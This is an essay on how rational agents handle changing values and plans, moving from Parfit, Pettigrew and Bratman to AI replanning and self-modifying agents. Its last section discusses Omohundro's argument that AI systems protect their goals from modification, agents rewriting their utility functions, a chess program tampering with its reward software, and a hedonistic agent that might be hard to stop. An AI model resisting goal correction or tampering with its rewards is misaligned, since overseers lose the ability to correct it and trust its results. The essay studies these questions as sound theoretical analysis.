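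Parfit disputes the argument that a young man should defer to his older self because people grow wiser. If the young man can foresee a particular change of mind and thinks it will be an improvement, Parfit says, he has in effect already changed his mind. A more modest young man might doubt that his present ideals are more likely to be right than his later ones. But the same modesty would lead him to give weight to the ideals of other sensible people, not just to his own later ones.

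A person can also give too much weight to how she will feel about a choice afterwards. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at about forty, but the risk will be gone in three months. If she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she is glad she didn't wait, because waiting would have produced a different child. This seems a poor reason not to wait, since her gladness would result from the choice and doesn't show that it was a good one. Cheragh, who is thinking of writing a novel, would regret either choice. Writing it would raise her literary standards above the quality of the book, so she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay where they are and she will wish she had.

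Brink still defends equal concern for every part of one's life. Someone who sacrifices something now for a greater good later is compensated, because the same person receives the benefit. When present and future ideals unavoidably conflict, Brink asks how good each one is. If one is worthless, the agent has no reason to serve it, whether it is present or future. If both are worthwhile, the agent should aim for substantial success in each. A young athlete, for instance, might limit her training to leave room for a later profession. If substantial success in both is impossible, the agent might accept modest success in both or toss a coin.

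This is sensible advice for the athlete, but the nobleman could use it only after deciding whether socialism or a landowner's life was worthwhile. Brink's test depends on which ends are good, so it goes beyond instrumental rationality.

### Goals he used to have

If it doesn't matter when a person has a desire, past desires should count along with future ones. Parfit imagines that for fifty years his strongest desires are that Venice be saved and that he be one of the people who save it. He pays regularly into a preservation fund. Then he develops a new passion and stops caring about the city. He has only a few years to live, so if strong desires count for more the longer they last, his fifty years of desires about Venice could outweigh everything he will want from now on. He would then have to keep paying, even though he no longer wants to and never will again.

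Many past desires no longer count because they were conditional on lasting. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises usually wants to do so only if she still feels like it then. The nobleman could also ignore a past ideal that he now rejects. But some lost desires were neither conditional nor based on an ideal the person now rejects. From the age of seven to twenty-four, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later came to prefer another career. He lost the desire without ever coming to think poetry less worthwhile. Most of us would find it hard to believe that he now has a strong reason to write poems.

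Anyone who agrees admits that the date of a desire can matter. Parfit then asks why we should give full weight to desires we don't have yet, if we may ignore desires we no longer have. One possible answer is that the man of fifty will have to live with what the young man does, whereas the boy who wanted to be a poet won't suffer if his older self becomes a philosopher. This explains why Erik should consider how he will feel at ninety. It is less convincing for desires in general, because people also want things they will never experience, such as the survival of Venice after their death.

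### Weighing the selves

Pettigrew came to the problem after wondering for more than a decade whether to adopt a child. He knew that adopting would leave him less time for his friends, and he had also seen new parents come to value time with a child above time with friends. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I* Pettigrew proposes that someone in this position should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. The collective's utility for each option is a weighted average of the utilities that the past, present and future selves assign to it. Pettigrew averages only the utilities and takes the probabilities from the present self.

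Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have a child. If she doesn't, her values will stay the same, and being childless is worth 8 to her both now and later. Having a child is worth 2 by her present values but 12 by the values she would have as a parent. Ignoring past selves, let *w* be the weight of her later self and 1 − *w* the weight of her present self.

Childless: (1 − *w*) × 8 + *w* × 8 = 8

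Child: (1 − *w*) × 2 + *w* × 12 = 2 + 10*w*

Having a child scores higher than staying childless when 2 + 10*w* is more than 8, so *w* must be more than 0.6. At *w* = 0.5 having a child scores 7 and she should stay childless, while at *w* = 0.7 it scores 9 and she should have the child. The present-aim theory is a special case of the formula in which *w* is 0 and only her present goals count. Equal concern for present and future is another special case, in which *w* is 0.5.

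The nobleman's goals will change whatever he decides, so both choices involve the same two selves. Suppose giving the land away is worth 10 to the young man and 0 to the older one, and keeping it is worth 0 to the young man and 6 to the older one. The result depends on whether the weight he gives each self stays the same as he ages.

| Weights | When he chooses | Give away | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|
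| Half to each self | Young | 5 | 3 |
| Half to each self | Middle-aged | 5 | 3 |
| 0.7 to the present self, 0.3 to the other | Young | 7 | 1.8 |
| 0.7 to the present self, 0.3 to the other | Middle-aged | 3 | 4.2 |

With equal weights, he gives the land away and does not want to revoke the gift, even after he has lost his ideals. The weighted average works as a single utility function for his whole life, so it satisfies the fixed-goal assumption. If he always gives extra weight to the self who is choosing, his ranking later reverses. He might pay one lawyer to draw up the document and then another to break it. Pettigrew denies that being open to such losses shows that a person is irrational, but the reliable-plan assumption fails for anyone whose weights shift this way.

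### Where the weights and the numbers come from

One way to weight the selves is by how closely each resembles or depends on the present one. Parfit thinks it can be rational to care less about one's further future because the psychological links to it are weaker. Brink objects that an addict would then have less reason to give up his addiction the more quitting would transform him, and a neo-Nazi would have less reason to become tolerant. We usually think such people have especially strong reasons to change. These weights would also count the older nobleman least when his ideals had changed most, which would favor his younger, socialist self.

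The averages also assume that one unit of utility means the same for every self, although each self's scale has an arbitrary unit. Halving all the parent's numbers changes only the units, but it makes having a child worth 6 to her instead of 12. Having a child then scores 2 + 4*w*, which is never more than 6, so the woman should stay childless whatever weights she uses.

Pettigrew examines several ways of putting the selves on a common scale. The zero-one rule gives each self's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. This treats someone who cares intensely about her life as having no more at stake than someone who is mildly content with anything. Other methods match the scales at points or intervals that the selves supposedly value equally. If a week of flu is as bad for the woman after she becomes a parent as it was before, its badness could serve as the common unit. The comparison is probably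 easier within one life than between strangers, because a person keeps many of her likes and dislikes when her main values change. Still, she has to assume that the flu matters equally to both selves, and she can't prove it from their choices alone.

### When the utility is missing

The example assumed the woman knows that the parent will value having a child at 12. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that the woman can't know this. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if, as Pettigrew explains, it changes our values, and epistemically transformative if it teaches us something we could not have learned without it. Paul thinks having one's first child is usually both.

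The strike traveller faced ordinary uncertainty, in that she didn't know whether the train would run but knew what each outcome would be worth to her. The prospective parent, however, may be certain that she will have a child and still not know what value to put in the table for that outcome. According to Paul, she therefore can't decide by comparing expected utilities if she wants to base her decision on what her life will be like.

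Pettigrew responds by dividing the outcome more finely. The prospective parent can treat "having a child and finding it worth 12" and "having a child and finding it worth −2" as separate outcomes and estimate their probabilities from what other parents report. If these are 0.7 and 0.3, having a child is worth 0.7 × 12 − 0.3 × 2 = 7.8 to her later self on average. That is slightly less than 8, so she should stay childless at any weight.

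Paul objects that someone who chooses in this way replaces her own point of view with statistics about strangers, so the choice is not authentically hers. That seems too strong, since people reasonably rely on others' experience when they choose a medical treatment. One weakness of the reports, though, is that they come from parents whose values have already changed. Some may simply be glad of the child they have, as Deborah would be. Paul suggests asking instead whether one wants to discover what the new life is like. A woman can answer this from what she cares about now, but wanting to find out is only one of her present goals, and others may count against it.

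### Working towards a value one does not have

Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), thinks people don't usually acquire new values by weighing one self against another or by a single leap into the unknown. One example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to value classical music. It bores her now, but she suspects there is something in it worth hearing and works for months to hear it. Callard calls this aspiration and distinguishes it from ambition, in which a person already understands what is good about her goal.

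The means-end model can describe part of this. The student's end is to appreciate music, and going to class is a means to it. Pettigrew's Giang has a similar end. He values seriousness and dislikes frivolity, but he would like to be a little more frivolous and expects to become so if he spends more time with his friend Gail. A utility function can assign high utility to "Giang with slightly different values" as easily as to a holiday in Cardiff.

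However, the model leaves out why the student wants to appreciate music. If she wants to impress people, she already understands her end, and she could stop once she had learned to sound knowledgeable. An aspirant isn't satisfied with that, because she is trying to respond to what is good in the music. Callard says that she acts on a proleptic reason, one she can grasp only partly until she has acquired the value.

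The student can't yet hear what is good in any of the music, so the end of enjoying whatever is worth enjoying in music has almost no content for her. She can't use it to decide whether an hour with a string quartet is a better means than an hour with an opera, so she relies on her teacher's judgement. A defender of the model might say that she has had this end all along and that the class merely gives her information about it, which would make her utilities as stable as the strike traveller's. That is a fair description of someone who already loves Bach and is finding out about Brahms.

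She can also expect her later opinion of the quartet to be better than her present one without knowing what it will be. This is a partial exception to Parfit's argument about growing wiser. He is right that if she could foresee the particular opinion and thought it better justified, she would already have changed her mind. The nobleman has no such trust in the landowner he will be at fifty. He thinks he knows exactly what that man will want, and he signs the document to prevent it.

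## Agents with limited time to think

The music student's tastes change because she hears more music. But a person's plan can also change when her goals are the same and she has learned nothing new from outside, because she has thought harder about what she already knew. The strike traveller would change her plan this way if she noticed only at breakfast that, according to a timetable she has owned for weeks, the coach arrives too late for her meeting. The reliable-plan assumption makes an exception only for new evidence, and the timetable is hardly new evidence.

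### Learning by thinking

Ian Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) starts from a difficulty that the statistician Leonard Savage raised about the theory of personal probability. The theory requires a person to act on the logical implications of everything she knows. If she has to bet on a remote digit of π, she must therefore compute the digit, even if computing it costs more than she could win. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and suspected that trying to do so would lead to paradox.

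Further thought can change a plan, as an example with a smaller number shows. Suppose someone offers a woman a bet and asks for her answer tomorrow. The bet costs £2 and pays £3 if 1,517 is not a prime number. She can see that 1,517 is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, and she puts the chance that it is prime at one half. The average payout is then £1.50, which is less than the price, so she plans to refuse. Before she answers, she works out that 37 × 41 = 1,517, so she accepts.

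The usual rule for updating, which explained how the traveller should respond to a rumour, doesn't explain why the woman changed her mind in the bath. It follows from arithmetic that 1,517 is not prime, so an ideal agent would have been certain of it from the start. Hacking proposes counting something as possible for a person until she knows that it is false, even if logic rules it out. On this view, the woman's probabilities were rational both before and after she did the multiplication, which gave her information much as a newspaper might have.

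She could even have planned for it, by deciding to refuse unless she found a factor. So if we count the results of thinking as evidence, the reliable-plan assumption can still hold for questions that an agent knows she hasn't answered. The timetable case is harder, because to plan for the discovery that the coach arrives too late, the traveller would have to wonder whether it does, and then she would look it up. An agent can't list all its future conclusions in advance, because that would mean reaching them now. This limit also matters for programs that have to rely on their successors.

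Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, attribute such lapses to shifts in attention. Most people struggle to think of an English word ending in "mt", but agree immediately that "dreamt" is one. Elga and Rayo represent a person's state of mind with a family of probability assignments, one for each condition under which she has to choose. As her attention shifts, different obvious logical facts become available to her, and she uses those to maximise expected utility. She can be reasonable by everyday standards both in the evening and at breakfast, yet choose differently because different facts came to mind.

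### Small worlds

Savage knew that nobody could follow his theory in full. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) he contrasted the proverb "look before you leap" with "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". A person who followed the first proverb to its limit would make a single decision at the start of her life, choosing a policy for every situation she might face. Savage thought this ridiculous as practical advice, and pointed out that we can't even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. He therefore applied the theory to "small worlds", simplified situations with few enough states and acts for a person to consider them all before choosing. He had no rule for selecting a good small world and thought the choice was probably a matter of judgement and experience.

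The strike traveller's tree is a small world, in which the 6 she gives the coach stands for everything that might follow from taking it, including where she sits, whether she gets any work done and what she does if it breaks down. Savage made the same point about a man choosing between two cars. The man treats owning a car as the outcome, but owning it leads to many further choices with uncertain results, so the utility he assigns to it is a guess about how those will go. When he faces those choices he will draw a more detailed tree, but the proof that the best plan still looks best later applies only to his first tree.

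### Plans with gaps

Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which people fill in as they go. Suppose the traveller decides on Monday to visit her sister on Friday, without deciding how to get there. She now has to work out how to travel and who will feed the cat. Her decision also rules out options that conflict with it, so if a neighbour invites her to dinner on Friday, she can decline without comparing the dinner with the visit. Millgram explains in a review of Bratman's essays that, for Bratman, a plan is by definition something that starts out sketchy, that the agent has to fill in when the time comes, and that she needs a special reason to give up.

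The plan saves her effort only if she mostly avoids reconsidering it. If she reconsidered it at every invitation, she would have to compare the visit with the alternatives again and rethink everything she had since arranged around it. Her sister, who has swapped a shift to meet her, would soon stop making arrangements. An ideal traveller could forget her plan overnight and lose nothing, but one who thinks slowly would have to work it out again and might reach a different answer.

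In the late 1980s Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack proposed a design for an artificial agent based on this account. One mechanism filters out options that conflict with the agent's existing plans. A second overrides the filter when a quick test suggests that an option is important. A call from a hospital would pass this test, but the dinner invitation would not. Such an agent will sometimes dismiss an option that was better than its plan, and will sometimes stop to reconsider its plan only to keep it. A more sensitive override makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common.

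### Refusing to reopen the question

Holton uses the same idea to defend people who resist temptation. In his example, Homer resolves to go running every morning, starting on Saturday. When the alarm goes off he is warm and tired, and if he reconsidered he would sincerely conclude that he should stay in bed. Holton argues that even if Homer would be rational to revise his resolution once he had reconsidered it, reconsidering it could still be irrational, provided that Homer has good habits about when to reconsider. With such habits, he would think again if he had sprained an ankle, but not while he is in a poor state to judge.

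This makes resolute choice less mysterious. Steele and Stefánsson doubted that an agent could sensibly follow a plan when it prefers, all things considered, to do something else. Homer has not formed that preference, because he got up before weighing the options. This explanation is less help to someone who has already reconsidered, or to the person holding the vial of toxin, who can quickly see that drinking it gains her nothing.

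A habit of not reconsidering plans also protects bad ones. Someone who chose a law career at nineteen to please an uncle might stay in it for forty years because he never asks whether he should. Bratman (2016) raises this worry about his own theory, asking why the stability of plans is not "a kind of bad faith". One reply, which he gave in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, is that we should judge such habits by their consequences.

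That reply doesn't show that the lawyer's career is a good one. Bratman accepts that we can't create a reason to do something merely by intending to do it, so not reconsidering a plan adopted for bad reasons doesn't make the plan any better. The lawyer may be right not to reopen the question in the middle of a trial, but when he should reopen it depends on what he could gain by doing so.

### The value of further thought

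The value of further thought is the expected gain from making a better choice minus the cost of thinking. Suppose an agent's planned option is worth 10. A rival is worth 14 with probability 0.25 and otherwise 6, and the agent could work out which by thinking. The rival's average value is

0.25 × 14 + 0.75 × 6 = 8

so an agent that doesn't think any further should keep to its plan and get 10. An agent that works out the answer will switch if the rival is worth 14 and otherwise keep to its plan, which gives it on average

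0.25 × 14 + 0.75 × 10 = 11

Finding out is therefore worth 1. The agent should reconsider if doing so lowers its payoff by 0.8, because it still comes out 0.2 ahead on average. It should not reconsider if doing so lowers its payoff by 1.5, because the loss would exceed the expected gain, even though there is one chance in four that it is passing up a better option.

Thinking is useful only if it might change what the agent does. Suppose an agent can take an option worth 10 or a rival worth either 14 or 6, and can learn the rival's value by thinking. If the rival could never be worth more than 9, learning its value would gain the agent nothing. The expected gain is greatest, at 2, when the chance that the rival is worth 14 is one half. When that chance is 0.9, the gain is only 0.4, because the agent would choose the rival without thinking and would rarely be wrong.

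Thinking is worth less when it is unreliable. Suppose a quick check gives the right verdict four times in five, whichever value the rival has. It will favour the rival 35% of the time, and the chance that the rival is worth 14 will then be about 0.57. The rival's average value is then about 10.57, which is 0.57 more than the planned option. The check is therefore worth 0.35 × 0.57, or about 0.2, a fifth as much as a certain answer.

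These calculations assume that the agent will judge what it discovers by its present goals. On Friday night, Homer can't assume this about himself at six in the morning. He expects that thinking more in bed would lead him to a worse choice, so he would not want to do it even if it took no time or effort.

### Deciding whether to think

The agent needed to know the figures 14, 6 and 0.25 to tell whether thinking was worthwhile, and finding those figures takes thought too. If reconsidering would gain the agent 0.2 but making the estimate would lose it 0.3, it would be better off without the estimate. But to know that, it would have to estimate the value of making the estimate, and so on. This regress is one way the paradox Savage feared might arise.

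Most people stop the regress by habit. Bratman emphasises that we usually leave a plan closed without considering whether to reopen it. The economist Herbert Simon proposed a similar habit for choices in general. His 1955 paper considers someone selling a house who sets an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it, without working out the best moment to sell. If no such offer comes, the seller can lower the price. This is satisficing, which Simon, unlike Tenenbaum, recommended because people's knowledge and powers of calculation are limited.

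The habit itself could still be a bad one. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian propose a standard for judging it. They compare whole programs instead of single decisions. A program *l* is bounded optimal for a machine M in an environment E if, for every other program *l′* that the machine can run,

V(*l*, M, E) ≥ V(*l′*, M, E)

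where V is the expected utility of running that program on that machine in that environment. One of their examples is a machine that sorts letters. A program that reads addresses more accurately but too slowly will miss its deadlines, so the best program depends on how fast the letters arrive and how fast the machine is. The machine never has to ask whether to think longer, because its program already determines how long it thinks.

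This ends the regress for the machine, but someone still has to find the program, and designers have limited time too. An imperfect agent that could rewrite its own program would have to do the designer's work itself. Russell and Subramanian also offer an easier standard. A program meets it if, on hard enough problems, it would do as well as the best program if its own machine were faster by some fixed factor. The theory still doesn't cover the search for the program, but this is reasonable, since we can judge whether a habit has served someone well even if she didn't work this out before adopting it.

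Psychologists use the same approach, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call resource-rational analysis, to explain how people think. People estimating an unfamiliar quantity often start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little. On this approach, stopping early can be sensible because each further adjustment takes about as long as the last but improves accuracy less. However, a researcher could make almost any bias look sensible by choosing the assumed time and effort of thinking to fit the behaviour, so the explanation is convincing only if there is independent evidence for those assumptions.

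*Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents* goes further and gives up the search for the best plan. It argues that a realistic agent should choose actions by choosing plans that contain them, but can't simply rank plans by expected value. One difficulty is that plans differ in scope, so it makes little sense to compare a plan for Friday with a plan for the whole month. Instead, the agent keeps one overall plan and looks for changes that would improve it. It expects to revise this plan whenever it thinks of an improvement, so it is less committed to the plan than the reliable-plan assumption describes.

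### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

How often an agent should reconsider its plans is partly an empirical question. *Introducing the Tileworld*, by Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette, describes a simulated robot in an unpredictable simulated world, both of which experimenters can adjust. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the best way for an agent to manage its thinking depends largely on its environment.

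Kinny and Georgeff's *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991) tested this in a simpler version. Holes appear at random on a grid with obstacles and later disappear. The agent scores by reaching a hole before it disappears, and the world keeps changing while the agent plans a route. Kinny and Georgeff varied how long planning took and how quickly the world changed relative to the agent's speed. A bold agent carried out its whole plan before planning again, while a cautious agent reconsidered after every step.

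Bold agents did well when the world changed slowly, because they collected points while cautious agents spent time confirming plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents could do better, because they noticed sooner that a hole had vanished or that a better one had opened nearby. When planning took longer, each check used more of a cautious agent's time, so boldness remained the better policy in faster-changing worlds.

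Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that kept to their plans but reacted to certain events. A bold agent did better if it replanned when its target disappeared or a nearer hole appeared. This is much like the override that Bratman, Israel and Pollack had proposed, and it saves most of the time that checking at every step would take. The experiments don't test Bratman's other reason for stability, since the simulated agent had nobody to coordinate with.

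### When should an artificial agent replan?

Planning can do harm even when it takes no time. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) had a large language model play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and search for a target in a graph it could only partly see. Both environments pause while the model thinks. Paglieri and colleagues told it to write a new plan at every step, at various longer intervals, or never, and it did best at intermediate intervals in both environments. In the graph search, the agent that planned at every step backtracked most often, which suggests that it kept replacing one adequate plan with another.

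They express the choice in the same terms as the value of further thought. An agent should replan when the expected improvement over its existing plan outweighs the computation, the delay and the instability of frequent changes. When told to plan "only when necessary", the model tended to plan either always or never. They then trained a smaller model on examples of mixed behaviour and had it practise in the game with a penalty for longer plans. It scored slightly better than the larger, untrained model (0.387 against 0.379) and generated 85% less text. The training probably accounts for much of this, and both models date from 2024. A better planner might lose less by changing plans, since on their account instability does more harm when the plans are poor.

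In other settings, replanning less often hurts performance. *Look Ahead* (2026) tested a controller that simulates possible actions before choosing, and found that more frequent replanning generally improved its reward. A wider and deeper search helped when the controller replanned often, but lost its advantage when the controller followed each plan for longer. *Planning as Descent* (2025) found that replanning every 16 steps instead of every step cut computing time from 100 to 10 milliseconds per step, but made performance worse. Performance fell much less for a version trained on varied and imperfect examples, which was better at recovering after it strayed. These agents were mostly correcting small deviations, which is what bold agents do worst.

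Constant replanning can also leave an agent unable to act. In *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* (2026), agents had to find routes across three maps where conditions changed. Planning took only milliseconds, yet in 0.6%, 10.8% and 11.1% of cases on the three maps, it took longer than the resulting plan stayed valid. An agent that responded by planning again might never set off. Designers can prevent needless changes of plan with a fixed rule. In *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026), the controller normally has to follow a new plan for a minimum number of steps before replacing it. Like Simon's house seller, it doesn't have to calculate whether more thinking would be worthwhile.

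Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, derives a general rule for plans that have gone wrong. The agent should patch a slightly damaged plan, replace a badly damaged one, and give up when even the best new plan is not worth carrying out. The rule also penalizes a revision for each action it changes, because other people may have made arrangements around the old plan.

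For example, suppose a fresh plan is worth 40, minus 3 for producing it, and changes 24 actions, while a patched plan is worth 35, minus 1 for producing it, and changes 3. If nobody else is affected, the fresh plan is better, by 37 to 34. If each change makes other people worse off by *s* and the agent takes this into account, the fresh plan is worth 37 − 24*s* and the patched plan 34 − 3*s*, so the patched plan is better once *s* is more than about 0.14. If nothing is subtracted for producing the fresh plan, *s* has to be more than about 0.29.

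Tewari concludes that an agent able to replan without effort should stick to its old plan only for the sake of those who rely on it. Of Bratman's two reasons for keeping plans stable, saving thought and letting others rely on them, only the second would then remain. But the argument assumes that a fresh plan is the best one available. The model that Paglieri and colleagues tested lost no game time by replanning and had nobody relying on it, yet it did worse when it always replanned. An agent whose new plans are often no better than its old ones has a reason to keep to a plan even when it is alone and thinking takes no effort. Tewari supports the rule with proofs, simulations and a loose comparison with earlier experiments, which don't show how often real planners are good enough for it to apply.

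Tewari also shows that if every revision takes a fixed amount of time or effort, an agent whose plan is gradually getting worse should tolerate a small decline. It will therefore keep following a plan it would not choose if it were starting afresh. An agent like this prefers to continue once it has accounted for the effort of changing course, unlike the self-torturer who stops at 60 because he planned to. An observer might still mistake its behavior for resolute choice.

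## A chess program that can rewrite its own goal

An agent that keeps replacing its plans still uses one goal to decide which plan is better. A program that can edit its own code might be able to replace the goal too. Nothing seems to keep such a self-modifying agent's utility function fixed, so the fixed-goal assumption looks especially doubtful for it. But several theorists have argued that a rational agent that can change its goals would make sure they stayed the same.

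### Why an agent would protect its goals

The best-known version of the argument comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who claimed in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would protect its utility function from modification. If an agent's goals change, it will later work for the new goals instead of its present ones. An agent that judges the change by its present goals will therefore usually decide against it.

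In a 2008 talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent then works against its original goal, which is worse than failing to achieve it. Milder changes also do some harm by the agent's present standards. According to *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot would resist if someone tried to make it value draughts as well, because it would then play less chess.

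The argument treats goal preservation as a means. The robot has a reason to keep its current goal because it will serve that goal better if it still has it later, even if it has no special attachment to its own utility function. The young nobleman had the same reason to remain a socialist.

Omohundro mentions three exceptions, all of which arise because a program must store its utility function physically. An agent's goal might refer to the stored function itself, for example if its utility were the length of time that function had the value zero. An agent short of memory might delete parts of the function that it never expected to use. In the third case, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, an agent adds a desire for revenge to its utility function and then shows the new function to an opponent. The farmer who could not sincerely threaten to let the lane fall into ruin could do so if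 she could rewrite her preferences in this way.

### Three ways to value the same rewrite

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned the argument into theorems and found that it holds for some kinds of agent and fails for others. Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface. At each step it types a command, such as a knight move, and receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1. The reward depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. The program's utility at each step is its latest reward, and the designer expects the program to look for good moves. But a bug in the interface lets the program type a certain command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

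In the model, each action determines both what the agent does in the world and which utility function it will have at the next step. In a second version, the agent directly chooses its next policy, the rule that will pick its actions. The model deliberately exaggerates the agent's powers by letting it make any change to itself at any time. If an agent would not misuse even this much power, one with fewer opportunities to change itself should also be safe.

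Whether the program types the command depends on how it values the future. It might score future events by its current utility function or by the one it will have then. It also has to predict its later moves, either from how it chooses now or from how it will choose after the change. Everitt and colleagues use these differences to define three kinds of agent.

An agent is hedonistic if it scores the future by the utility function it will have at that time, regardless of how it predicts its later moves.

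An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function and predicts that it will go on choosing as it does now.

A realistic agent also scores the future by its present utility function, but it predicts that its later moves will follow from the change.

Suppose the program's discount factor is 0.9, so that utility one step later counts for 0.9 as much. Counting from the step after the change, a steady utility of *u* per step is worth

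*u* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = *u* / (1 − 0.9) = 10*u*

Normal play scores 0.6 a step, or 6 in total. If the program rewrites its utility function, it no longer has any reason to pick good moves. Suppose its careless play then scores 0.05 a step by the original function, or 0.5 in total. By the rewritten function, the same play scores 1 a step, or 10 in total.

| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of rewriting | What it does |
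|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.5 | Declines |

The hedonistic program gets 10 because it scores the future after the rewrite with the rewritten function. The ignorant program predicts that it will keep playing as well as ever, so typing the command seems to make no difference. The realistic program predicts the careless moves and scores them with its current function.

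Like a naive agent, the ignorant program is wrong about its later choices. The realistic program reasons like a sophisticated agent, except that it can prevent its change of goal by not typing the command. The sophisticated agent with k = 0.2 can't stop his preference from reversing as the 50 comes near.

### Why the theorems hold

A hedonistic agent can do no better than to rewrite its utility function (Theorem 14). Utility in the model is at most 1 per step, so with a discount factor of γ, a future is worth at most 1 / (1 − γ), which is 10 here. A function that always returns 1 reaches this maximum whatever the agent does afterwards. So the program has a reason to rewrite unless it already expects to earn the maximum by playing chess. Foreseeing that it would then play carelessly would not deter it, because the new function gives careless moves a 1 too.

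The hedonistic agent's actions afterwards are harder to predict. Everitt and colleagues worry that it might care only about surviving to enjoy its new utilities and be hard to stop. They also accept that it might not mind being shut down.

An ignorant agent assigns the same value to a policy whichever rewrite it includes (Theorem 15). The agent predicts its later moves from its present policy, so the rewrite doesn't change those predictions. It also doesn't change how the environment responds or how the agent scores the results. Every term in the two sums is therefore the same, which is why the program gets 6 in both cases. Because the agent is indifferent, it may rewrite itself by accident. Physical damage counts as a rewrite in the model, so an ignorant Mars rover might drive into a rock and wreck its own computer without foreseeing any loss.

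By Theorem 16, if a realistic agent starts with the best policy by its original utility function, every later policy it adopts will also be optimal by that function. Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since they measure performance by what these agents maximise. The theorem also establishes that the agents' successors perform well.

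The proof is similar to the one for the strike traveller, with one term in the sum for each possible next observation. If a successor would make a worse choice than the program would after some observation, the term for that observation is lower. No other term can be higher to compensate, because the original policy is already optimal. The program therefore keeps its own policy or picks a successor that is just as good. The same argument applies whenever that successor considers a successor of its own, and so on at every step.

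A realistic program may change itself in harmless ways. It may replace its code with a faster version that makes the same moves, or adopt a successor that would play badly in positions it will never reach.

The proof requires every observation to have some chance of occurring, which Everitt and colleagues' definitions ensure. Otherwise, a realistic agent could choose a successor that would blunder after an observation the agent considers impossible, since this choice would not lower its expected utility.

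Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved a weaker result. He assumed that the discount factor stays constant, that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. Under these assumptions, an optimal agent never changes itself, because if a change could improve on its policy, the policy would not be optimal. But this result depends largely on the rule about strict improvements, and Everitt and colleagues point out that it also holds for ignorant agents. The ignorant chess program would keep its goal under this rule because it rates both options at 6, so changing the goal is not a strict improvement. If it settled ties by tossing a coin, it might lose its goal at any moment, while a realistic program would still keep it.

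Hibbard also explains why such an agent can still improve its model of the environment. It evaluates a new utility function by what the function would lead it to do, but evaluates a new model by how well the model fits what it has observed. Like the strike traveller, it can change its probabilities without changing its utilities.

### What the realistic program has to be like

Theorem 16 assumes an agent that judges the future by its present goal, foresees what each rewrite will do, and always picks the action it judges best. It also assumes what Everitt and colleagues call modification-independence, which means that a rewrite neither raises nor lowers utility in itself and affects the world only through the agent's later actions.

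*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) divides modification-independence into three assumptions. The first is that the agent's reward function does not directly affect anything outside the agent. The second is that it carries no information about what will happen in the environment. The third is that the agent cares about the state of the world at each moment, not about what its reward function will then be. Omohundro's exceptions break these assumptions. An agent that shows an opponent its desire for revenge affects the opponent's behaviour before taking any revenge, and an agent whose utility depends on its stored function cares about that function.

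These assumptions also fail in the toxin puzzle. Suppose the billionaire made his offer to a program and could read its utility function at midnight. If the program could give itself a lasting desire to drink the toxin, it would get an outcome worth 990,000 dollars by its original standards instead of nothing. A realistic program would therefore change its goal *because* it judges the change by its current goal.

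The theorem also does not stop the program from cheating. The program's utility equals the reward it receives, so it might tamper with the chessboard software to make it report a win at every step. This would be a great success under its present goal. Omohundro warned of the same danger in a robot whose goal is to maximize the number in its win counter, since it could increase the number without playing chess. He thought the designer could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of what should happen in the world.

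Hibbard tried to show how an agent could have such a goal. In one of his examples, the agent observes the changing state of its environment and earns 1 for each step on which it predicted the state correctly. It can predict the state on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so it earns an average of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875 a step. If it fed itself false observations, it would lose track of the state and earn only 0.5, so it keeps observing the environment. However, accurate observations are useful to it only when they improve its predictions, so it would lose nothing by ceasing to observe a fully predictable environment that it had already learned.

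Many actual learning systems don't meet the conditions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that model-free agents, which learn from rewards without predicting the future in detail, don't evaluate future scenarios by their present utility function. Q-learning, a standard method, fails in another way, because it estimates an action's value by assuming that the best actions will follow, even if the agent will do something else. This makes it more like the ignorant agent than the realistic one. So Omohundro's argument describes a drive that an agent will have if it reasons in a particular way, which an intelligent system might not do.

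### Small errors that grow

No agent in a complicated world optimises perfectly or knows everything relevant. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) used the same model to examine whether an almost perfect agent would depart only slightly from its goal. They considered four kinds of imperfection. An agent may make choices slightly worse than the best, have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, or discount the future too heavily. Only the first can cause a loss that grows over time.

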